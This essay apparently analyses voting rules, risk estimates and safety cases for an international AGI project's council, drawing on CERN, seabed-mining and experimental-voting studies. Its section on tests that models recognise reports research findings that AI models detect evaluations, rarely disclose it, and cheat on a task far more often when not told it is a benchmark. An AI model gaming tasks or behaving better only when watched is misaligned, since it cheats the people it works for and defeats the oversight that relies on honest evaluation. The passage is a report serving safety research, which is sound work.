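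Governments could also disagree about who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing people for their machine-learning publications, because many researchers in the field know little about catastrophic risk. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Either way, a government that wanted approvals could appoint eminent machine-learning researchers as its experts, while a more fearful one could appoint safety specialists.

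### What a safety case can prove

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries now use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but too little of the method. Aerospace engineers build the safety case for an engine while designing it, and the case depends on their design decisions as well as on tests, such as the one for bird strikes. Most work on AI safety cases focuses on deployment, when developers argue that a finished model is safe because they have not found it doing anything dangerous.

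That is a serious weakness for a board that must also make scaling decisions, some of them before there is a model to test. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. For example, developers might explain how they had changed the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and why they had rejected a design that performed better but made the model's reasoning harder to read.

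Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that serves only to justify a decision already made. An AGI project could easily produce one, because the developers who write the case also want approval. As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggested in an influential paper on AI safety cases that the board also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

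Hastings-Woodhouse proposes another way for the board to hear objections, adapted from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process. Commission staff who disagree with a technical decision can take their case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command. In her version, a surrogate could speak for dissenting staff to keep them anonymous. This would help the board only if someone on the staff had noticed the problem.

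### Tests that models recognise

Much of the evidence in a safety case would come from tests, and newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the research group IAPS, cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so someone reading its answers would rarely have known.

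A model's awareness of being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal states during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

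*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, reports a small experiment on the effect in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Peralice gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

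If dangerous behaviour followed the same pattern, a test that the model recognised as a test would reveal only about a fifth of it. A board could correct its estimate if it knew how much such tests understate dangerous behaviour, but nobody has measured this for behaviour rare enough to matter at a limit of 0.1%.

### How far apart the experts are

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, estimated in 2023 that the chance of catastrophe was 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10% to 25%.

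Some of this disagreement is about what the question means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts do not specify a time period, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some other existential catastrophe. Experts also make different assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

Even estimates that specify a period can measure different things. In March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six (about 17%), with AI contributing about ten points. But Ord's estimate covered any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well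 as extinction. His broader definition may explain some of the threefold gap on AI.

A board's estimate of catastrophic risk could depend greatly on who its members are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the audience's median, before the event began, was between 40% and 60%. The gap does not show that opinion had shifted, because the audience had chosen to attend out of interest in the subject, and the wording and date of the question also differed.

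All these figures cover decades of AI development, but the board would need to know the risk of a single step. Hastings-Woodhouse expects estimates for the next step to be more accurate, and thinks they may improve as the team gains experience. That is plausible for dangers that cause small accidents first, but a team that has never seen a loss of control has little evidence to check its forecasts of one.

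Experts agree much more about procedure than about the size of the risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 safety practices. Of those who answered, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16%. Governments could therefore create a board with widespread expert support and then find that its members' estimates of the risk from the first training run differed by a factor of a thousand.

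### Three estimates, three decisions

The board would also need a way to combine its members' estimates. Suppose three experts put the risk of a run at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. Their mean is 3.4% and their median is 0.1%. The board could also take the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds against a catastrophe are 9,999 to 1, 999 to 1 and 9 to 1. Multiplying 9,999, 999 and 9 together and taking the cube root gives odds of about 448 to 1, or a risk of 0.22%.

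If the members of the example council accepted the result, they would vote as follows.

| Method | Combined estimate | Votes in favour, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4% | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | 4 |
| Median | 0.1% | 6 |

With the same system, experts and governments, the vote would depend on which average the board reported. The run would win a two-thirds majority with the median, fall one vote short of a simple majority with the geometric mean, and have almost no support with the arithmetic mean.

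The best way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each has a different theory of how AI systems behave, and each theory is equally likely to be right, then the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates. If one of three experts says 10%, that estimate alone contributes more than three percentage points, because it has a one-in-three chance of being right. If the experts instead disagree because each makes random errors in judging the odds, the mean gives too much weight to those who erred upwards, and the median or geometric mean would be better.

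How much one government could influence the board's estimate also depends on whether the board uses the mean or the median. Suppose eight of nine experts estimate the risk at 0.05% and the ninth says 10%. The mean is almost 1.2%, so under a limit of 0.1% a single appointee could block the run. The median would stay at 0.05% even if the ninth expert said 90%. Using the median therefore prevents one government from blocking a run through an appointee who exaggerates the risk, but it also prevents an honest expert who has found a flaw that the others missed from changing the result.

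The geometric mean is vulnerable to extreme optimism. If the most optimistic of the three original experts said one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the combined estimate would fall from 0.22% to about 0.05%. An answer of zero would make the combined estimate zero, whatever the others thought. A board that used this method would need to forbid such answers, or at least require strong evidence for them.

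The choice between median and mean makes a large difference in real data too. The AI researchers' estimates from 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A project would therefore need to choose its method before the experts reported, since anyone who had seen the estimates could pick the method that gave the answer they wanted. The Council should also see every estimate and the reasons for it, because a lone estimate of 10% might be the most useful information the board provides.

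### Splitting the estimate from the limit

If the board estimates the risk and the Council sets the limit, the project can take a step that most members oppose. Suppose three governments each have an expert on the board who shares their estimate. The project will go ahead if the board estimates the risk at under 1% and the Council sets the limit at 1%.

| Member | Estimate | Tolerance | Is the risk under 1%? | Is 1% acceptable? | Go ahead? |
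|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.5% | 0.1% | Yes | No | No |
| C | 3% | 1% | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | | | Yes | Yes | No |

The experts from A and B outvote those from C on the size of the risk. On the Council, A and C outvote B on the limit. The run goes ahead, although B and C would both have refused it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule that treats members equally and works the same way for every question will make the group contradict itself for some combinations of individually consistent opinions.

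The split can be defended if C trusts the board's experts more than its own. C lost on a question of fact, so it should then lower its estimate to 0.5% and approve the run, which puts two of the three in favour. But if C's expert noticed something the others overlooked, C has good reason not to defer, and the split hides a majority against the run.

The mismatch can also make the project too cautious for its members. Suppose one member estimates the risk at 1% and would tolerate 2%, a second estimates 3% and would tolerate 4%, and a third estimates 3% and would tolerate 0.1%. The first two would go ahead. But the median estimate is 3% and the median tolerance is 2%, so a project that compared the medians would stop.

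A higher threshold on each question would prevent the outcome in the table. Suppose a council of nine lets the project go ahead only if seven members agree that the risk is under the limit and seven agree that the limit is acceptable. At most two can dissent on each question, so at least five must agree with both. Six votes would not be enough, because three different members could dissent on each question, leaving a majority of six opposed. The Council could also hold a final vote on the run itself, but this would give governments a second chance to overrule the experts for political reasons.

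### One report behind every vote

If nine governments rely on the same risk report, and such reports are wrong 5% of the time, no voting rule can remove that error, because all nine governments share it, as in the unanimity example.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters most when the estimated risk is very low. An expert's estimate assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Let *A* mean that the argument is sound and *X* that the catastrophe happens. Then

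P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, scientists put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

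Suppose the board reports that a training run has a 0.01% risk, but 5% of such reports are wrong, and the risk is 2% when they are. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. Eight members of the example council would vote for a run at 0.01%, but only five would at 0.11%. Even if the board reported zero risk, Member 1, which tolerates 0.001%, could approve a run based on one report only if fewer than one such report in 2,000 was wrong.

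The 5% is an assumption, but serious errors are common enough to make it reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the underlying theory, the model of the particular problem or the calculations. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

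Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is close to zero, an error is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because nearly every alternative value is higher. This would be less of a problem for a board that reported a 10% risk.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Two teams that are each wrong 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if half of each team's errors came from a shared cause, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both would be wrong about 2.6% of the time. Giving the risk monitoring team its own staff and manager would achieve little if the team used the developers' tests. It would need to collect some of its own evidence, for example by studying the model's internal workings or looking for dangerous behaviour in ordinary use.

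### CERN's reviews of its own collider

Physicists have faced a similar problem with particle colliders. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island started running, some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He also discussed strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, though he thought a strangelet disaster implausible too. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that his attempt at reassurance seems to have started a new controversy.

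Similar fears arose about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A panel reported in 2003 that the collider was safe. CERN's management later commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which again found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Their main argument was that the Earth had already survived similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays with at least as much energy as the collider's beams had struck it more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> times, equivalent to about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole research programme.

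This reasoning had a gap, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would probably move fast enough to leave the Earth, whereas one created in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues added further arguments. They expected any microscopic black hole to decay almost at once, although nobody had yet observed the radiation this would involve. A stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if it began at high speed. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop uncharged ones too, and these stars have survived cosmic-ray collisions.

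Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of layered case because one argument can hold if another fails. But even a finding that a disaster is impossible depends on the reasoning behind it, and Ellis and colleagues did not estimate the chance that all their arguments failed together.

Physicists' theories also changed during these years. In 1999, Wilczek had dismissed the idea of black holes at the Long Island machine. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites two papers from 2001 that discussed black holes at high-energy colliders, including the Large Hadron Collider. Ellis and colleagues accepted that some theories with extra dimensions might allow them, so they could not base their case on black holes being impossible.

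Another weakness of the 2008 review was its limited independence. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and the management that commissioned it wanted to start the collider. The review could still have been right, and the collider has since run for years without harm. That is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a collider with a 1% chance of causing a disaster would probably have run safely too.

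An AGI board would have a harder task than the physicists did. It could learn from smaller models, but it would have no natural equivalents of an AGI project to study. The board would have to rely more on theory and on tests of the system itself, so the independence of its members would matter more.

### Two thirds to say no

The CERN reviewers gave advice that management was free to reject. At the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, governments vote after hearing from experts, but the rules favour one outcome. The treaty *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994) sets out these rules.

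A company or government that wants to explore or mine the seabed must submit a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plan and decides its recommendation by simple majority. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of those voting reject it. The opponents also need a majority in each of the Council's four chambers, which represent major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining, major exporters, and developing countries. If the Council has not decided within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

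The chambers make rejection especially difficult. The investors' chamber has four seats, so rejecting a plan there takes three votes if all four members take part. Two investor countries could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members opposed. The commission now has 41 members, so if everyone voted, 21 experts and two governments would be enough to approve a plan.

If the commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan, but approval needs two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Which side needs the supermajority therefore depends on the experts' advice.

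The same rules would greatly affect the example council. The table assumes that all nine members accept the board's risk estimate and vote according to their tolerances.

| Rule | Effective limit |
|---|---|
| Six votes needed to approve | 0.1% |
| Board recommends approval, six votes needed to reject | 0.5% |
| As above, and two of members 7, 8 and 9 must also vote to reject | 2% |

A favourable recommendation raises the risk limit fivefold, even though the experts have not persuaded any government to tolerate more risk. Giving the three most risk-tolerant members their own chamber, as the largest investors might demand, raises it a further fourfold.

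There is a reasonable case for such a rule in mining, because companies spend heavily on exploration and need to know that governments will not refuse a sound plan for political reasons. The 1994 agreement also had to satisfy developed countries that objected to the original regime. A mistaken approval could damage an ecosystem, which is serious but much less serious than a catastrophe that reaches every country.

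The Authority's Council still follows its commission in difficult cases. In July 2026 it granted three extensions of exploration contracts, all recommended by the commission (IISD, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). One went to Nauru Ocean Resources, which was in a legal dispute with the Authority over how it handles possible breaches of contract. France, Germany and several others said that approval should not affect the outcome of the inquiry into contractors' compliance, and Greenpeace questioned whether the company had acted in good faith. The decision does not show that the two-thirds rule forced the result, because these were extensions rather than new plans. By the end of that session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining.

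An AGI treaty could reverse the seabed rule. The board's refusal would be final, and failing to answer would count as refusing. The Council could vote only if the board approved. For the example council, the risk limit would then be 0.1% or the board's own limit, whichever was lower. This rule would cause more needless delay. If the board and the Council each wrongly blocked 10% of safe systems, and their mistakes were independent, the project would lose or postpone 19% of them.

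## Deciding again at every step

A Council that never approved a risk above 0.1% could still accept a much larger total risk, because its limit applies to one step at a time. If ten steps each carry a 0.1% risk, the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.0%. The table gives the totals for the example council if every step carries the maximum risk allowed.

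| Rule | Limit per step | Total over 10 steps | Total over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Two thirds | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Simple majority | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Member 8 holds 52% of the votes | 2% | 18% | 45% |

Whether the growing total risk is a fault depends on the test of caution. Under the impartial test, ten worthwhile steps can justify a total risk of 1%, but the ceiling test would also require the project to limit the number of steps.

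A limit per step also favours small steps. Developers whose training run carried a 0.15% risk would lose a two-thirds vote, but they could divide it into two runs of 0.075% each and win both votes. More frequent reviews also raise the total risk allowed. Over a hundredfold increase in computing power, a limit of 0.1% would allow about 0.6% in total with a review at every doubling, but only 0.2% with a review at every sixfold increase. The true risk would probably be lower with frequent reviews, because the project would catch problems sooner. But to keep the total allowed from rising, the Council would have to lower the limit as the steps got smaller.

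### A budget for the whole project

A risk budget would cap the project's total risk. The founders would set a limit, say 1%, and subtract the estimated risk of each step they approved. After four steps at 0.1%, they would have 0.6% left. When none was left, the project would stop.

But estimates change. Suppose that after those four steps, researchers discover that the models had recognised the safety tests, and that each step had really carried a 0.4% risk. The project has then used about 1.6%, which is over its 1% budget, although nothing has gone wrong. Members who want to continue would say that those dangers are past and only future risk matters, and an impartial decision-maker would agree. But if the Council stopped counting each risk once the project had survived it, the full 1% would always be available. Such a large error is also a good reason to distrust the next estimate.

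Estimates of the risk from earlier steps could also be revised downward. A team running out of its risk budget would have a motive to conclude that those steps had been safer than it first thought. A cautious treaty would therefore shrink the remaining budget when these estimates rose but not enlarge it when they fell.

Before the first step, the founders would need to agree how to count each step's risk against the budget. The three expert estimates in the previous section were 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. Their mean, 3.4%, is more than three times a 1% budget, while their median, 0.1%, would leave room for nine more such steps. The founders would also need to count risk over time, because a model in daily use continues to carry a risk long after the vote that approved it.

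A project could easily use up its risk budget on early steps that achieved little. To prevent this, the treaty could let each step use at most a tenth of what remained. The first step could then carry a 0.1% risk and the tenth about 0.04%. The budget would never run out, but the limit would tighten as the systems became more capable and, presumably, more valuable. Members would then want to enlarge the budget. This should take more votes than approving a step, because otherwise members with enough votes to approve a step could also raise the limit on its risk.

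### Learning while a risky policy runs

Members will probably become more confident as the project goes on without an accident, but they should not become much more so, because a run of successes can rule out a large risk but is only weak evidence against a small one. If members initially think the project's methods are equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 0.2% risk at every step, ten steps without an accident should lower the chance that the methods are dangerous from 50% to only 49.5%. If dangerous methods carried a 20% risk per step, the same record would lower that chance to about 10%.

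*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009) models voters who choose at every moment between a safe policy and a risky one. The safe policy gives everyone the same payoff. The risky one helps some people and hurts others, as opening a country to foreign trade does, and at first nobody knows which group they are in. While the risky policy runs, those it helps occasionally receive a payoff that proves they are winners, and anyone who has received nothing grows steadily more pessimistic. If the group returns to the safe policy, it stops learning and never tries the risky one again.

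A person deciding alone would try the risky policy for a while even if it seemed slightly worse than the safe one, because they could keep it if it turned out well and drop it if it did not. A voter cannot count on being able to do either. A majority of winners may impose the policy for good on a voter who loses from it, which Strulovici calls the loser trap, or a majority of doubters may end it when the voter benefits, which he calls winner frustration. These risks make the experiment less attractive, so majorities stop too early.

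The effect can be large in a group of nine. Suppose the risky policy gives winners twice the payoff of the safe one and gives losers nothing, and the voters' discount rate equals the rate at which winners' payoffs arrive. In Strulovici's equations, a person deciding alone would continue the risky policy until their chance of being a winner fell to 33%. If four of the nine voters already knew they were winners, the other five would end the policy once their own chance fell to 42%. Someone maximizing the total payoff for all nine would continue until that chance fell to 6%.

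Strulovici proposes raising the number of votes needed to continue, on a timetable fixed at the start. A good policy should produce more winners over time, so the group can require more support later. Letting voters choose the next threshold as they go does not reliably work, because whoever is in control at the time will choose one that suits them.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for a catastrophe that everyone shares. There would be no winners who could force the losers to continue, and Strulovici finds that when a policy is good for all voters or bad for all of them, a joint vote produces the right amount of experimentation. This mostly removes his reason for expecting majorities to stop too early, but some of it could remain if members tolerate different levels of risk. A cautious member might refuse a fairly safe training run because it expected the others to outvote it later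 on whether to deploy the AI.

Voters in the model can also return to the safe policy, and Strulovici leaves irreversible decisions for later work. A loser in the model gets nothing, which is mild compared with a pandemic. Voters learn only by trying the risky policy, whereas an AGI project could learn a good deal from safety research during a pause.

In a variant of the model that is closer to AI, any news is bad, and each uneventful day makes voters more optimistic. Strulovici shows that a majority can then continue for too long, because people the policy has not yet hurt ignore those it has hurt. The people hurt in this model survive and can still vote, but in an AGI project the first clear bad news might be the catastrophe itself. The Council would therefore need to treat small accidents and near misses as reasons to stop.

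### An extra vote that caught mistakes

*Collective Experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2019) tested a simple version of Strulovici's model on 96 students at George Mason University. Groups of three decided whether to start a risky project, whether to continue it, and finally whether to adopt it. Each player had an even chance of being a winner. Adoption paid winners 500 tokens and losers 50, while the safe option paid everyone 350. After each of the first two stages, a winner had a 50% chance of learning that they were one.

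Half the students voted by simple majority at all three stages. The other half skipped the middle vote, which in theory was the best rule. The theory predicted that if exactly one player had learned by the middle vote that they were a winner, the other two would mistakenly end the project for fear of ending up in the losing minority later.

In practice, groups in this situation ended the project only 33% of the time. Players who had seen no good news of their own should have voted to stop, but about 55% of their votes were to continue. Players were also too optimistic at the final vote. When only one player had good news by then, adopting the project was a bad choice for the group, but groups that had skipped the middle vote still adopted such projects 36% of the time. Groups that voted at every stage adopted them 22% of the time, because they had already abandoned some of them.

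The middle vote also ended some good projects. When at least two players had good news by the end, groups with the middle vote adopted the project 75% of the time, compared with 94% for groups without it. On balance, the vote still helped. Freer and colleagues estimate that groups with it earned about 3 tokens less than if they had chosen the safe option, and groups without it about 14 tokens less. Over the last five of the 15 rounds, groups with the vote earned 8 tokens more than the safe option would have paid, while groups without it still earned slightly less.

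The participants were students playing for $10 to $40, and their projects had winners and losers rather than a danger they all shared. But the finding gives a reason to have several checkpoints even if no new evidence arrives between them, because if members tend to be too hopeful, a second vote gives them another chance to stop.

### When to stop gathering evidence

At each checkpoint the Council would also have to decide how long to keep testing. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study of this kind of decision. Participants had to guess which of two answers, equally likely at the start, was correct. A display showed the current probability of each answer and became more informative over time. A correct guess earned $2, and each minute of waiting cost 40 cents.

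Of the 130 participants, 34 worked alone and 96 worked in groups of three. In half of the groups' sessions, each round ended when two members agreed on an answer, and in the other half all three had to agree. Everyone in a group saw the same display and received the same payment, so in theory the voting rule should have made no difference. The best policy was to wait until one answer was 81% likely.

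The averages below come from an earlier version of the study, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022). That version also includes 124 people who had to choose their waiting time in advance.

| | Certainty when free to stop | Time taken | Certainty with time set in advance | Time chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in theory | 81% | 39 seconds | 72% | 30 seconds |
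| Individuals | 77% | 34 seconds | 75% | 42 seconds |
| Majority of three | 73% | 23 seconds | 74% | 36 seconds |
| All three | 82% | 47 seconds | 76% | 40 seconds |

When groups were free to stop, majorities decided in half the time that unanimous groups took, but they could expect to be wrong in about 27% of rounds, compared with 18% for unanimous groups. Unanimous groups were slower because they had to wait for their most demanding member. Reshidi and colleagues also assembled imaginary groups from people who had worked alone. The imaginary unanimous groups closely matched the real ones, but real majorities were faster than imaginary ones. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people voted sooner because they wanted a say before two others settled the matter.

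People also accepted less certainty the longer they waited. In the last 15 rounds, the certainty at which majorities decided fell by almost one percentage point with each extra five seconds, according to the study's *Online Appendix* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2024). The drop was less than half as large for groups that had to be unanimous. Someone who had refused to decide at 80% certainty might settle for less half a minute later, although the cost of waiting another second had not changed.

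Groups that had to decide unanimously earned the most after paying for their time, but only by a few cents a round. The experiment penalized both kinds of error equally, and accuracy would be worth far more if one of them were a catastrophe. The experiment's unanimity rule also differed from the rule a Council would use to approve a training run. All three players had to agree on either answer, so a single doubter could prolong the search for evidence but could not impose a refusal. A Council could copy this by letting any member ask for more tests, within some limit, and requiring less than unanimity in the final vote.

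### Runs that come back for another vote

A project that loses a vote on a training run can do more tests and ask again next month, but no later vote can undo a catastrophe caused by an approved run. If members sometimes misjudge systems, repeated votes also make it more likely that an unsafe one is eventually approved. In the earlier example, where each of nine members independently misjudged one unsafe system in ten, a simple majority approved 0.09% of unsafe systems. If the developers could resubmit a rejected system for up to ten votes in total, and members made fresh errors each time, the figure would rise to about 0.9%.

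*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) gives a related reason for requiring more than a simple majority. In their model, voters can start an irreversible project now or vote on it again later. They know whether they would gain from it now, but not whether they would gain from it later. If there were only one vote, a simple majority would be the best rule on average. When voters can wait, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds. For a group of nine, that means six votes.

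The prospect of a second vote distorts the first one. People who would lose from a good project now vote against it, hoping it will pass later, when it might benefit them. People who would gain from a bad project now vote for it, because they expect it to pass later anyway and want the early gains. A higher threshold makes later approval less likely, which weakens both motives. The projects that return for a second vote are also worse than average, since the best ones passed the first time. When a second vote is possible, simple majority becomes the worst of the rules Messner and Polborn compare, worse even than unanimity.

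The option to wait can make a group worse off overall, which could never happen to a person deciding alone. Messner and Polborn show that the harm disappears if the second vote can have a higher threshold than the first. They doubt that this would often be practical, because nobody could say objectively whether a proposal was new or an old one presented as new. An AGI project would have the same difficulty, since developers could retrain a rejected model slightly and give it a new name.

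The result assumes that voters differ only in whether they gain from a project, and that projects with large and small costs are equally common, so it does not give the right threshold for catastrophic risk. A danger that threatened everyone would need its own threshold. But the worry about repeated attempts applies to any irreversible decision.

### Pressure that grows with the project

People often continue with a bad investment because they have already spent money on it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. A Council could make this mistake as its members spend more on a project, but even a perfectly rational member would accept more risk as the project neared completion.

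Suppose a training run costs five units and would bring benefits worth six. Before it starts, the net benefit of going ahead is one unit. A member that puts the harm of a catastrophe at 999 units, and sees no dangerous rival, would tolerate a 0.1% risk. Once the project has spent four units, finishing costs only one more, so the net benefit of continuing is five units and the member would tolerate a risk of about 0.5%. Its limit is now about five times as high, though its values have not changed and it has made no mistake. To hold a member to its original limit, the Council would have to fix that limit before the project spends the money.

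Members may also loosen the rules themselves. Anthropic is an unusually well-documented example because it publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders.

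The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the same argument more fully, saying that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

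Opinions differ on how much this weakened the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave Anthropic's oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

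The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In the terms used earlier, the company has tied its risk tolerance to *q*, the danger from rivals.

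Each of these changes had a reason, and some of the reasons may be sound. Gradual loosening is hard to prevent because a Council under pressure would also have plausible reasons each time. A treaty could make loosening slower than it is for a company, whose board can approve a new policy by itself. It could also apply any looser rule only to systems the project had not yet begun, so that members could not loosen a limit to approve a model it was already developing.

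### Expiry dates, pauses and fixed waits

Giving every approval an expiry date would prevent a project from continuing just because its members couldn't agree to stop it. On the example council, requiring six votes to renew a model's permission keeps the risk limit at 0.1%. If the permission had no end date and stopping the model took six votes, the model would stay in use until the risk estimate passed 0.5%.

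Each renewal is another chance for error and bargaining. If each member misjudges one safe system in ten, a six-vote rule blocks about 0.8% of safe systems at a single vote. Over ten renewals, a safe system has an 8% chance of losing its permission at least once, or 42% under a seven-vote rule. A sudden shutdown could do harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, so the treaty would need to allow time for an orderly withdrawal. It might also require renewal every year for routine uses and every month for riskier ones.

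A Council could make pausing easier than resuming, in the spirit of Weitzman's unequal shares for advancing and retreating. For example, any three of the nine members could order a pause, and ending it could require seven votes. Three determined members would then have something close to a veto. To limit that power, the treaty could give each pause a maximum length and require new evidence before the same members called another. But if work resumed automatically when a pause expired, continuing would again be the default, so resuming should require new approval from the Council.

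Messner and Polborn modelled votes to cancel a project after it had started. They found that cancelling should still take a supermajority, because a simple majority would drop too many good projects as soon as most voters were temporarily losing from them. This may not be a reason to make safety pauses difficult. Their model required the same number of votes to start a project as to cancel it, and it dealt with projects that disappoint some of the voters, whereas a safety pause would respond to a danger that all members shared.

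A fixed wait removes the members' choice about timing. A treaty might, for example, require the project to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Reshidi and colleagues' results suggest that such a wait would help somewhat but waste some time. Majorities that had to set their waiting time in advance took 36 seconds instead of 23, but were only slightly more certain at the end. They could not stop early when the answer was obvious or continue when it was still unclear. A Council could get more from a fixed wait by treating it as a minimum and having a separate team run tests during it. The end of the wait should not count as approval, although it does for mining plans at the International Seabed Authority.

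The delays would add up, as the risks do. A hundredfold increase in computing power would involve 360 to 540 days of waiting if the project had to wait at every doubling, or 120 to 180 days if it had to wait at every sixfold increase. Suppose there were a 2% chance each year that a rival would cause a catastrophe, and that the project could remove this danger by finishing its next step. A 90-day wait would then add a risk of about 0.5%, five times the maximum that the example council could accept for the step itself by a two-thirds vote. The wait would make sense only if the rival had to wait too, or if finishing the step would do little to stop the rival.

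## Members who leave and people who have no vote

If the Council refuses a training run, a member that wanted it could withdraw, carry out the run at home, and become the rival that makes waiting dangerous. No court can force a sovereign government to obey the Council, so a vote binds only those members that would rather accept losing than leave.

If a member wants to accept more risk and loses the vote, it can leave and do the training run itself, provided it has the chips, money and researchers. A cautious member that leaves gives up its vote and its share of the benefits, and would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

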